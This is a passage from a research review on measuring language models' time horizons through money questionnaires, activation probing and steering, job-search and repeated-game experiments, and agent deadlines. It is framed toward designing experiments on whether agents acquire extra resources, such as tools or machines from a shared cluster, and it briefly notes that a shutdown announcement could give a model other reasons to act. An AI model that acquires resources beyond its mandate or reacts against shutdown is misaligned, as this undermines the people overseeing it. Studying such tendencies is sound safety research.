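| 20 years | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 97 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the right answer is always 0%. The original Qwen3-4B's answers changed smoothly with the deadline but were still wrong most of the time. It seems to have chosen longer investments for longer deadlines without checking whether they would pay out in time.

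Instruct-2507 looks undecided only because of the order effect mentioned earlier. At these deadlines it almost always picked whichever option came first, and swapping the options changed its answer in at least 94% of pairs. When the prompt gave no deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time, and the order hardly mattered.

With a two-year deadline in the prompt, the share of long-term choices fell from 96% to 50% because the model's stable preference gave way to a habit of picking the first option. An experimenter who looked only at these averages could mistake the change for a shorter planning horizon.

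Balancing the order of the options does not solve this, because a model that habitually picks one position will then appear indifferent on average. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time when it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. The pooled rate was 62%, which looks like a mild preference. An indifference point estimated from pooled answers could also be an artefact of option order.

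Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' high scores to a crude rule: take the short option whenever the deadline is under ten years away. They cite the jump from almost 0% to 99% at ten years, and the smaller Claude models' return to following the order of the options at 20 and 50 years.

The test can't distinguish a fixed ten-year cutoff from a proper check of the delivery date, because the larger sum always arrived after exactly ten years and both would produce the same jump. With deadlines beyond ten years, both options pay out in time, so a model that chooses by the order in which they are listed has no clear preference but has not misunderstood the deadline. Moving the larger payout to seven years in some prompts would separate the two explanations, since a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would answer incorrectly for deadlines of eight and nine years.

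### The deadline inside the network

Instruct-2507's errors could mean that information about the deadline never reached the part of the network that determines the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for that information in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its 36 layers as it processes a prompt.

One of their methods was probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a property from the model's activations. At layer 26, a probe distinguished short-term from long-term text with 99.2% accuracy. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so they also used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different deadlines, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed accordingly. The largest effects came from attention in layers 21 and 24, which moves information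 between positions in the text, and from the processing blocks in layers 31 and 35. All four of their methods for locating the preference pointed to layers 17–35, a broad range that covers about half the network.

The activations also show that the choice forms before the model writes its first word. At the end of the user's message, the activations are ordered by deadline, from seconds to centuries, but prompts that will lead to one choice still overlap with those that will lead to the other. Three tokens later, as the model's turn begins, the two groups have separated.

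So the network represents the deadline, but the model's choices don't reflect it. Part of the reason may be that the model must also compare the two-year deadline with the ten years the investment needs, and nothing in these results shows that it does. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar gap. They could read from the same layers, with 95% accuracy, whether a chain of reasoning contained earlier errors, yet those errors barely changed how confident the model's output was.

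A probe used as a manipulation check therefore has the same weakness as asking the agent how many steps remain. Either can show that the agent has received the information, but not that it acts on it.

It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The effect of patching attention peaked at a similar relative depth in all of them, but it was weaker in larger models. It restored about 90% of the original difference between choices in the smallest models and roughly 20–30% in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The computation appears to be more spread out in larger models, which would make it harder to find and alter in models much bigger than these.

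### Steering towards the long term

Experimenters can also use the same probe to steer the model. Its direction separates long-term from short-term text, so adding a vector in that direction to the activations should push the model towards the long term, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The best result was the odds ratio of about 3.4 mentioned earlier, which would turn an even choice into one where the model picks the long-term option 77% of the time. Steering worked best at layers 19–22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26, so the layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the best one to steer.

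Rios-Sialer and colleagues also steered the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team facing a major organisational challenge should focus on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 (clearly short-term) to +10 (clearly long-term). Steering shifted the ratings by an average of up to 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term. The model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about urgency and immediate steps when steered towards the short term. Because the rating instructions counted time-related words, some of this shift may reflect a change in vocabulary rather than judgement.

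The tests did not check whether a steered model gets deadlines right. It may not, because the vector pushes towards the long-term option in general, and a stronger preference for the long term leads to more wrong answers when the ten-year investment can't pay out in time. Steering would be useful for an acquisition experiment only if it also changed what an agent does over many steps.

### Patience in a job search

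Money questionnaires state both outcomes, but in most tasks an agent has to work out for itself what waiting is worth. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, estimated discount factors from a problem of this kind, the McCall model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker gets one job offer. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it, collect an unemployment benefit for the day and see a new offer tomorrow. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

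Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and each offer is either $100 or $200, with equal probability. With a discount factor β per day, a job at $100 is worth 100/(1 − β). Refusing it and waiting for $200 is worth U, where

$$U = 50 + \beta\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{200}{1-\beta} + \frac{1}{2}U\right)$$

Taking the $100 job and holding out are worth the same when the discount factor β is exactly 0.5, so a worker who takes the job has a β below 0.5 and one who holds out has a β above it. With a full range of wages, the lowest wage a worker accepts gives a single estimate of β.

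Cook and colleagues put many such offers to eight open models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and varied the benefit, the average and spread of the wages, and the daily chance that the process would end. The researchers counted a threshold only if the model mostly refused offers below it and mostly accepted those above. The larger models usually met this test, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. Even a clear threshold didn't always yield a discount factor, because some models accepted jobs that paid less than the benefit, which no discount factor can explain. Google's Gemma 3 had 1,080 usable thresholds, of which 874 gave a discount factor. For Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning, 324 of 758 did.

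The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 per day, which corresponds to a horizon of about one to five days by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − gamma). By contrast, a k of 0.0025 gives money one day away a weight of 0.9975. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the job-search estimates also varied widely within each model.

To test how much the results depended on wording, Cook and colleagues rewrote the job search as a mathematically identical decision about selling a financial asset. The table gives the discount factors their regression implies when the benefit is no higher than the average wage and the other settings are at their averages.

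| Model | Selling an asset | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Mistral Small 3.1 was the least patient model when selling an asset and the second most patient when looking for a job. Phi 4 was joint second most patient when selling an asset and the least patient when looking for a job. Even a ranking of models by patience therefore depends on the story in the prompt. Cook and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to prior knowledge, because in early tests many models immediately recognised the job-search problem from economics.

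It is also doubtful that these numbers measure a preference. The job-search prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income and gave it a probability of dying in each period. An agent following that instruction would discount only for the risk of dying. A lower discount factor could mean that the model valued later income less, but it could equally mean that the model miscalculated the value of waiting.

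The stated chance of ending gives the most direct evidence about horizons, because it determines how long a model can benefit from a wage and so in theory plays the same role as gamma. A higher chance should make waiting less attractive and lower a model's threshold for accepting a wage. In seven of the eight models it had no statistically significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation changed their thresholds, which were mostly around 200, by less than 2, while an increase of one standard deviation in the average wage changed them by 24 to 48. In the eighth model, OLMo 2, the threshold rose by 5.6 when it should have fallen.

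Attempts to make the models more patient had mixed results. Cook and colleagues gave the models personas that they expected to convey different levels of patience and risk tolerance, but these made hardly any difference. Steering vectors shifted Phi 4's discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but didn't change Gemma 3's. The vectors for patience and risk tolerance were about equally effective, so the results don't show which of the two a successful vector changed.

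### Waiting over many steps

Cook and colleagues put each job offer to the model as a separate question, although a real job search unfolds over time. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* describes a test in which an agent has to keep waiting. The test adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. The agents acted minute by minute for 19 minutes and could ask themselves questions along the way.

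In 19,200 runs, 75.9% of agents waited until the end, and about half of the others ate the treat at the very start. Persona had by far the largest effect. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, and almost eight times higher for one playing an older person. An agent described as craving the treat was much more likely to eat it than one described as neutral. When the experimenters removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly every agent waited.

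Most of the impatience therefore came from the descriptions the experimenters had written. The other conditions had smaller effects. Agents that could not see what the others were doing had 22% lower odds of eating in each minute, and agents required to question themselves had 42% higher odds than agents that could choose whether to. The second result suggests that manipulation checks may change an agent's behavior if they repeatedly ask about its situation.

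The marshmallow test requires little planning, because the agent is told what it will earn by waiting and only has to refrain from eating. To benefit from acquiring a tool, an agent has to notice that the tool would help, estimate the time it would save, give up some immediate progress, and then use the tool. An agent could therefore pass the marshmallow test every time without ever considering a second machine.

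### From hypothetical money to a multi-step task

None of these studies measured both a model's patience about money and its behaviour in a task where investing early brings returns later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list multi-turn and agentic settings among the open questions. One reason to expect a connection is that the same network produces both kinds of behaviour. Another is that steering the network changed both its forced choices and the emphasis of its open-ended answers.

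One stronger reason to expect a poor prediction is that the measures disagree even on simple questions. If we treat each step of a 40-step run as a day, an agent with a k of 0.0025 hardly discounts over the run and should acquire the five-step tool. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 should refuse it, because only a third of the total weight falls after the first five steps, and the tool is worth acquiring only if at least two-thirds does. Both values are within the range reported for language models.

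Questionnaire discount rates are also hard to apply to agent runs because the time scales differ. A step in a run usually takes seconds or minutes, and at a k of 0.0025 per day, an hour's delay reduces a reward's value by about 0.01%. If that rate applied during a run, the timing of a reward within a working session should barely affect its value to the agent, and any reluctance to invest would need another explanation. The rate may not apply, though, because an agent might discount by steps or effort rather than by clock time.

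Whose money is at stake also matters. On a questionnaire, a model might answer for itself, for a typical person or as a financial adviser. In a task, the reward is usually someone else's finished work, and the agent's instructions may say whether it can take on extra resources. A patient answer about $80 in 60 days is weak evidence of how the model will weigh finishing that work against following those instructions.

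An experimenter can avoid these conversions by offering the tool within the task itself, with different numbers of steps remaining, to find the point at which the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining it. Even then, an agent that accepts the tool only when at least 23 steps remain, rather than just over 15, may have a discount factor of 0.95, or it may expect to be stopped early or overestimate how long the tool takes to acquire.

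*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the general problem of distinguishing preferences from mistakes. Its experiments use 500 random scenarios for each of several games and vary the horizon, the payoffs and the other player's behaviour, so that different preferences favour different actions. The model is told the other player's rule in advance, which removes one source of mistaken beliefs that could affect the estimate.

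## Telling models when a repeated game will end

In the job-search study, the stated chance of ending barely changed what most models did. They may have ignored it or failed to work out how it should affect the lowest wage they would accept. Repeated games are easier to interpret because a short calculation shows how likely another round must be before the prospect of it should change a player's choice, and because economists have run the same games with people.

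The standard repeated game is the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more in any single round whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting.

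### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If gamma is the continuation probability, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − gamma) points. A player who defects from the start gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + gamma/(1 − gamma). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\gamma \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

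Defecting gains the player 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well as defecting if the player expects at least one more round. When gamma is 0.5, the expected number of later rounds is exactly one. As with the five-step tool, the player gives something up now and gets it back only if the game lasts.

Milder threats require a higher gamma to sustain cooperation. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This earns more than steady cooperation if gamma is below two-thirds.

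A known last round removes the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10 of 10, so both players should defect there. Nothing they do in round 9 can then affect round 10, so they should defect in round 9 as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. By this reasoning, called backward induction, players who care only about their own points never cooperate in a game of known length, however long. In the tool example, a deadline and a constant risk with the same average length gave opposite incentives only near the break-even point, but in the prisoner's dilemma they can lead to opposite predictions at any average length of two rounds or more.

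Theory permits cooperation above the threshold but doesn't require it, because two players who each expect the other to defect should defect at any continuation probability. Defecting when the future is long is therefore not a mistake. But a model that cooperates in a known last round either gives weight to something besides its own points or has not taken the ending into account.

### Three termination probabilities

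Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used these payoffs in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, where they entered language models in tournaments against ten programmed strategies, including tit for tat. Each prompt included the payoffs, the match's history, its probability of ending after each round, and an instruction to maximise total score. The table shows how often each model cooperated, in per cent.

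| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 77 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 87 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63 | 47 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 80 | – |

The continuation probabilities were 0.9 and 0.75, which are above both thresholds (0.5 and two-thirds), and 0.25, which is below both. At 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating, as it should have, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it did at 0.9 or 0.75.

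The opponents also changed between tournaments. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the high-scoring players gained copies while the others lost them. By the fourth phase of the 75% tournament, only Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting were left. Gemini was then playing almost entirely against defectors, which would lower its cooperation rate even if the stated probability had no effect on its choices.

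However, this can't explain most of the fall. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all decisions are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing how its opponent plays. Gemini's overall cooperation rate was 2%, so it can have cooperated on at most about 3% of its opening moves. The number in the prompt is the most likely cause.

The same arithmetic makes the rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate from 87% to 96% less surprising. Short matches leave little time to retaliate, so a player that nearly always opens by cooperating will have a higher overall cooperation rate as matches get shorter, even if its choices don't depend on the termination probability.

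Gemini's smaller fall, from 85% to 77%, is harder to interpret. Both continuation probabilities are above the thresholds, so the calculation does not explain the fall, and the mix of opponents differed here too. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between repetitions. All four models are now old, and newer ones could respond differently.

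The models had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that they often discussed how long the match might last. In one example, Gemini argued that a 25% chance of ending was a reason to maximise its points in the short term, although cooperation can be sustained at that probability. Defecting was still sensible because the opponent had defected in two of three rounds, but Gemini seems to have treated the probability as a general sign that the match would be short, without checking whether it was too high to sustain cooperation. Its explanation is stronger evidence that it noticed the probability than that it used it correctly.

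### Random stopping against fixed lengths

No laboratory can run an endless game, so economists use random stopping. After each round they roll a die, and the match ends if a particular number comes up. In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared this method with fixed-length games that lasted as many rounds as the random games did on average. If a four-sided die ends the match on a 4, the continuation probability is 0.75 and the average match lasts four rounds, so he compared it with a game of exactly four rounds. He compared continuation probabilities of 0.5 and zero with games of two rounds and one round, respectively.

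Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated this experiment with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their game, mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points, mutual defection earned each 35, and defecting against a cooperator earned the defector 100. The earlier formula gives a threshold of 35/65, or about 0.54, so only the four-round random game is likely enough to continue after each round to sustain full cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. The last two rows are simple averages for the four models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

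| Players | How the game ends | One round | Two rounds on average | Four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Random stopping | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| People | Fixed length | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| All six models | Random stopping | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| All six models | Fixed length | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| Models without Claude | Random stopping | 9 | 20 | 14 |
| Models without Claude | Fixed length | 9 | 16 | 18 |

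The one-round column shows whether wording alone affects the result. A game that continues with probability zero is the same as a game of one round, so the two versions should give the same result. They did for people, and a gap of 16 or 17 points appeared only when further rounds were possible. For the models, the gap was already 17 points in the one-round game and did not grow when further rounds were possible.

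In the four-round games, random stopping raised the models' cooperation from 24% to 38%. This result alone does not show that the models valued the future, because a gap of this size can also appear in one-round games, which have no future rounds. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models respond too strongly to prompts whose wording suggests a future.

Nearly all of the one-round gap came from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time in the random version of the one-round game and 37.5% of the time in the fixed version. The other four models showed neither the one-round gap nor a steady effect of a longer future. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, which theory allows at every continuation probability. Each model made only 32 decisions in each one-round condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

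The prompts also told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate in a paid experiment, following Dal Bó's original instructions. This makes the comparison with people closer, but a model could respond by imitating a student or recalling a famous experiment, without reasoning about the number of rounds.

People also cooperate less when the experimenter reduces their chances of meeting the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners were shuffled. With shuffling, the current partner may have no later chance to retaliate. Among the models, shuffling reduced cooperation most in Google's Gemma, by five percentage points, and raised it from 28% to 50% in Microsoft's Phi.

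### A kind of game or a number of rounds

A model could distinguish a game with a known end from an open-ended one without using the number of rounds left. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests for this with a public-goods game. Each of four players has 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token it contributes, but everyone does better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

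Teo tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with prompts that gave either the number of rounds or the chance of continuing. Only the 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions contributed more when the end was uncertain, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on the sampling temperature. The smaller models contributed about the same in both versions, as did the base models, which had not received that training.

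When the prompt announced the last round, the same 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one. People typically contribute somewhat less in the last round. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response associated with a type of game rather than working out what to do from its position in the game.

The five-step tool is worth acquiring with 16 steps left but not with 14, and a model that only distinguishes long futures from short ones would probably make the same choice in both cases. To detect real sensitivity to the horizon, an experimenter needs to test several horizons on each side of the break-even point, not just one very short run and one very long one.

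Changing the continuation probability can even have the opposite of the expected effect. *CoopEval* (2026) includes games in which players can see a partner's record with others, so a good reputation brings later cooperation. Reputation should be less valuable when the game is less likely to continue, yet reputation systems were more effective at lower continuation probabilities.

Newer models do react to a last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma included the total number of rounds (10) and the full history. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, Gemini 3 Pro never did, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in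 every round.

Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest case of a model using the stated end. It cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until round 9, then dropped to zero. A player using full backward induction would defect from round 1, but only by assuming that the opponent reasons the same way. Against tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because defecting in round 9 gains 2 points and then loses 4 in round 10.

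Opus 4.6's behavior is harder to interpret. It may have identified the last round and still favored a fair outcome, and its written reasons mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso also says the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. It cooperated in almost every first round and its cooperation rate fell during the game, but some of that fall could be retaliation against opponents that had defected.

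Even Gemini 3 Pro's result is weak evidence of whether a model would stop acquiring tools at the right time, because the model only had to recognise that no rounds remained after the current one. With the five-step tool, an agent must stop acquiring when 15 steps are left, long before any mention of a last step in the prompt.

### "Final round" against "99% chance of another"

When a model plays out a whole game, changing the stated horizon also changes what the opponents do, and therefore the history that the model sees. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, avoided this by giving models identical histories and asking for a single decision. They scripted seven patterns of past play, such as everyone cooperating or nobody cooperating, and showed the model either no history or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds. The current round was always number 41. One version of the prompt stated that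 this was the last round, and the other stated a 99% chance of another round.

The experiment covered 21 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, from seven families at three stages of training. Base models have learned only to predict text, fine-tuned models have also learned from demonstrations, and aligned models have received further training on preferences or rewards. The table shows four of the seven games. Its first two columns are averages over all stages, and the others show the change, in percentage points, from the final-round version to the continuing one.

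| Game and measure | Final round | 99% chance of another | Average change | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource extraction: chose to take less | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Public goods: contributed | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations: gave | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Traveller's dilemma: size of claim (0–100) | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

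In the extraction game, three players draw on a common resource, and each chooses a low or a high amount. In one version, each player earns 3.5 points if all take the low amount of 1 unit, and 3 points if all take the high amount of 1.5. A player who alone takes the high amount earns 4.5. By the same formula as before, players can sustain restraint when gamma is at least (4.5 − 3.5)/(4.5 − 3), or two-thirds. Restraint should therefore be sustainable at 99%, but in a final round every player earns more by taking the high amount.

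This game is the closest of the seven to an acquisition experiment, because the player decides how much of a resource to take. On average, aligned models showed restraint 25 percentage points more often when another round was likely, but the families differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

A long future should make a player take less from a shared pool, since the others can retaliate, but it should make an agent acquire more tools, since it has longer to use them. Payoffs in this game also depend only on the current round, so high extraction brings an immediate gain but doesn't help the player earn more later, and the resource doesn't run down.

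A realistic acquisition task could contain both incentives. An agent that takes extra machines from a shared cluster can finish more work over a long run, but the other agents also have longer to object or retaliate. If a longer horizon had no effect on how many machines the agent took, the two incentives might have cancelled out. An experimenter who wants to measure investment should therefore offer a resource that no other player needs.

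The public-goods result shows that the models were not simply applying the theory. With three players and a return of 0.6 per unit, the threshold is only one-third, so a 99% chance of another round should sustain contributions even more easily than it sustains restraint in the extraction game. Yet the average contribution rate hardly changed from the 74% in the final round, when keeping the money always pays more. Whatever led the models to contribute did not depend on there being future rounds.

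In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other, so their combined payoff is highest if both claim the maximum. Mentioning further rounds lowered claims by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This made players more competitive, whereas the same instruction made them more restrained in another game.

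The cause is also uncertain because the continuing version differed from the final-round version in three ways. It gave a 99% chance of another round, said that the current action would be visible in future rounds, and told the model to maximise its points over the long run. Liu and colleagues present their result as the combined effect of all three. The increase in restraint could come entirely from the phrase about the long run, which a model might associate with conserving a resource. A test that isolates the effect of the probability would change only that, for instance from 50% to 99%, and keep the goal and the statement about visibility fixed.

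Liu and colleagues compare this with human experiments that Dal Bó and fellow economist Guillaume Fréchette reported in 2011. Once people had experience with the game, they cooperated more when the continuation probability was higher. Models usually get no such practice. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, for example, each model saw only its current match and none of its earlier ones. A fairer comparison would let a model play several complete games in one context before the experimenter measures its response.

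In these experiments, only the game ends after the final round. A prompt announcing that the model itself will be shut down could give it other reasons to act, so the results don't apply directly to that case.

### Guaranteed rounds and matched controls

Random stopping produces little data on later rounds because many matches end early. At a continuation probability of 0.75, only about 8% of matches reach a tenth round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) avoids this problem by guaranteeing the first 200 rounds. From the end of round 200, each further round happens with probability 0.75, so players can still expect three more rounds on average. A matched control uses the same game with a finite horizon. Cooperation should be higher under random stopping if it comes from the prospect of further rounds, but similar in both versions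 if it is only a habit.

The two versions differ most when the guaranteed rounds run out. In round 100, both still have a long future. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200, which averages the point where they differ most with ten other rounds. If the control ended at round 200 and a model cooperated until the last round and then defected, as Gemini 3 Pro did, it would still score 91% over that window. Reporting the last round separately would show the difference.

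Kang's main result tables give one score per game and method, with no separate figures for the finite control, so they don't show how much of the behaviour depended on an uncertain end. The behaviour depended heavily on looking ahead. Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with a prompt that described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. The model never followed the cooperative path in the scored rounds when it chose actions directly or when it first predicted the opponent's next move. It followed the path at least 99.5% of the time when it used a planning procedure that guessed the opponent's strategy and simulated future rounds before choosing.

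The same model, with the same information about the future, behaved in opposite ways depending on whether something made it evaluate later rounds. The planner followed a strategy supplied in the prompt, so this doesn't show that it would have discovered cooperation by itself. An experimenter could presumably set how far such a planner looks ahead, which is impossible with the model alone. But the experiment would then measure the model and planner together, and its results might not apply to an ordinary agent built on the same model.

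### Checking what the prompt said

Experimenters often stop a game at a point they have not disclosed. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the code ended every game after at most 10 periods, but the players were not told about this limit. Liu and colleagues ran full games for 200 rounds, while the prompts gave a 99% chance of another round each time. An undisclosed limit makes games easier to compare.

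Problems arise when researchers don't tell models when a game will end but judge their play as if they had known. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected such a mistake in their own earlier paper, which covered 1,855 games between seven models. The earlier paper described a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 7 to 15 rounds, with the maximum known to the players, and compared their cooperation with what backward induction predicts. When they checked the implementation, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompts had given the current round number but no information about the end.

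Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison because backward induction requires players to know which round is the last. Their earlier account had made steady cooperation look like a failure to reason about a known deadline, but it was a reasonable response to not knowing when the game would end.

The audit also found that empty replies had made cooperation appear to decline, as it might if players expected the game to end soon. Some models used up their 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply, which the program recorded as a defection. This affected 1,498 of 1,920 moves by Moonshot's Kimi K2. Overall cooperation declined to 76% in the original records, but among valid replies it was still about 89% in rounds 11 to 15.

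An acquisition experiment could go wrong in the same way if the program recorded an empty reply as a decision not to acquire. If one horizon condition led to longer reasoning and therefore more empty replies, acquisition would appear to fall in that condition. Experimenters can guard against both errors by saving the exact text the agent received at each step, checking it against the intended horizon, and counting missing replies separately from decisions not to acquire.

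## Giving working agents deadlines, step budgets and set working times

In the repeated games, every horizon was a number of rounds. With a working agent, an experimenter can limit wall-clock time, turns or tokens. Wall-clock time is ordinary elapsed time, including time the agent spends writing and time it spends waiting for a program to finish. A turn is one reply from the model and whatever comes back, which makes it the closest match to a step in the formulas. Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes.

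The unit matters because an agent has to convert it into steps to tell whether a resource is worth acquiring. The five-step tool is worth acquiring when more than 15 steps remain. An agent with ten minutes left should acquire it if each step takes 30 seconds, because that leaves 20 steps, but not if each step takes a minute. A model can count its past turns because they are in the text it receives, but it can't tell how much time has passed unless that text includes timestamps or the agent runs a command that reads a clock.

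### A deadline on the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared time limits with turn limits in simulated job negotiations. An agent playing a hiring manager and another playing a candidate had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on several terms, such as salary and vacation days. For each message, the program deducted the time the model took to write it plus the time a person would need to say it at 150 words per minute. Both agents knew the speaking rate, but neither had a clock.

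The main experiment used two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. When the agents were told only the total time limit, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message also gave the seconds left, they reached a deal in 32%. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in 98–100%.

The agents could have worked out for themselves how many messages the time limit allowed. Those that knew only the total time wrote about 93 words per message, which takes 37 seconds to speak, so a 300-second limit allows at most eight messages. With a limit of eight messages, the same model reached a deal every time. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two limits aren't strictly equivalent, since a turn limit removes the need to choose between long and short messages. Still, the model could negotiate within a few exchanges when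 it knew how many it had.

With the countdown, the average value of the agents' offers and the length of the negotiations stayed about the same, but the odds that an agent would accept a given offer rose more than sixfold. For offers of equal value, the odds of acceptance were also five times higher with a 360-second deadline than with a 240-second one. If the agents had been pacing themselves, they should have settled more readily when they had less time. Perhaps they needed a certain number of exchanges before agreeing, and only the longer deadlines gave them enough time.

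A countdown also reminds the agent that a deadline exists, which could by itself change the agent's behaviour. To test this, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the original limit in every message without saying how much time was left. In a separate test, they told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each test had its own comparison groups because the results had drifted since the main experiment.

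| Model | Addition to the prompt | Limit given once | Limit given once, with the addition | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original limit repeated | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Original limit repeated | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | Original limit repeated | 19 | 16 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 2 | 36 | 24 |
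| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16 | 14 | 35 |

Repeating the limit helped much less than the countdown, so a reminder alone doesn't explain the countdown's effect. The instruction to track time affected the three models very differently. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the countdown, although it apparently made little use of such estimates without the instruction. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. When the experimenters removed the speaking delay, which made the negotiations much easier, the instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's closure rate from 98% to 21% at the shortest deadline.

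As in the marshmallow test, repeating a manipulation check could change the agent's behaviour. Asking the agent at every turn how much time it has left is much like telling it to track time, and may create the sensitivity to time that the question was meant to detect. The countdown is also an imperfect measure of that sensitivity, because a repeated reminder to act with urgency, which mentioned no times, led to even more deals than the countdown did.

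The countdown produced a statistically significant gain in only five of the ten models and settings tested. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either condition, which reflects its negotiating more than its sense of time. GPT-5 had a different problem: it wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message, and its average negotiation ended after two or three messages.

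An agent that deliberates longer on each step has fewer steps before a clock deadline. If an acquisition experiment compares a model with and without reasoning under the same ten-minute limit, the two versions have different horizons in steps, and theory may predict different choices for them.

### Time that passes between messages

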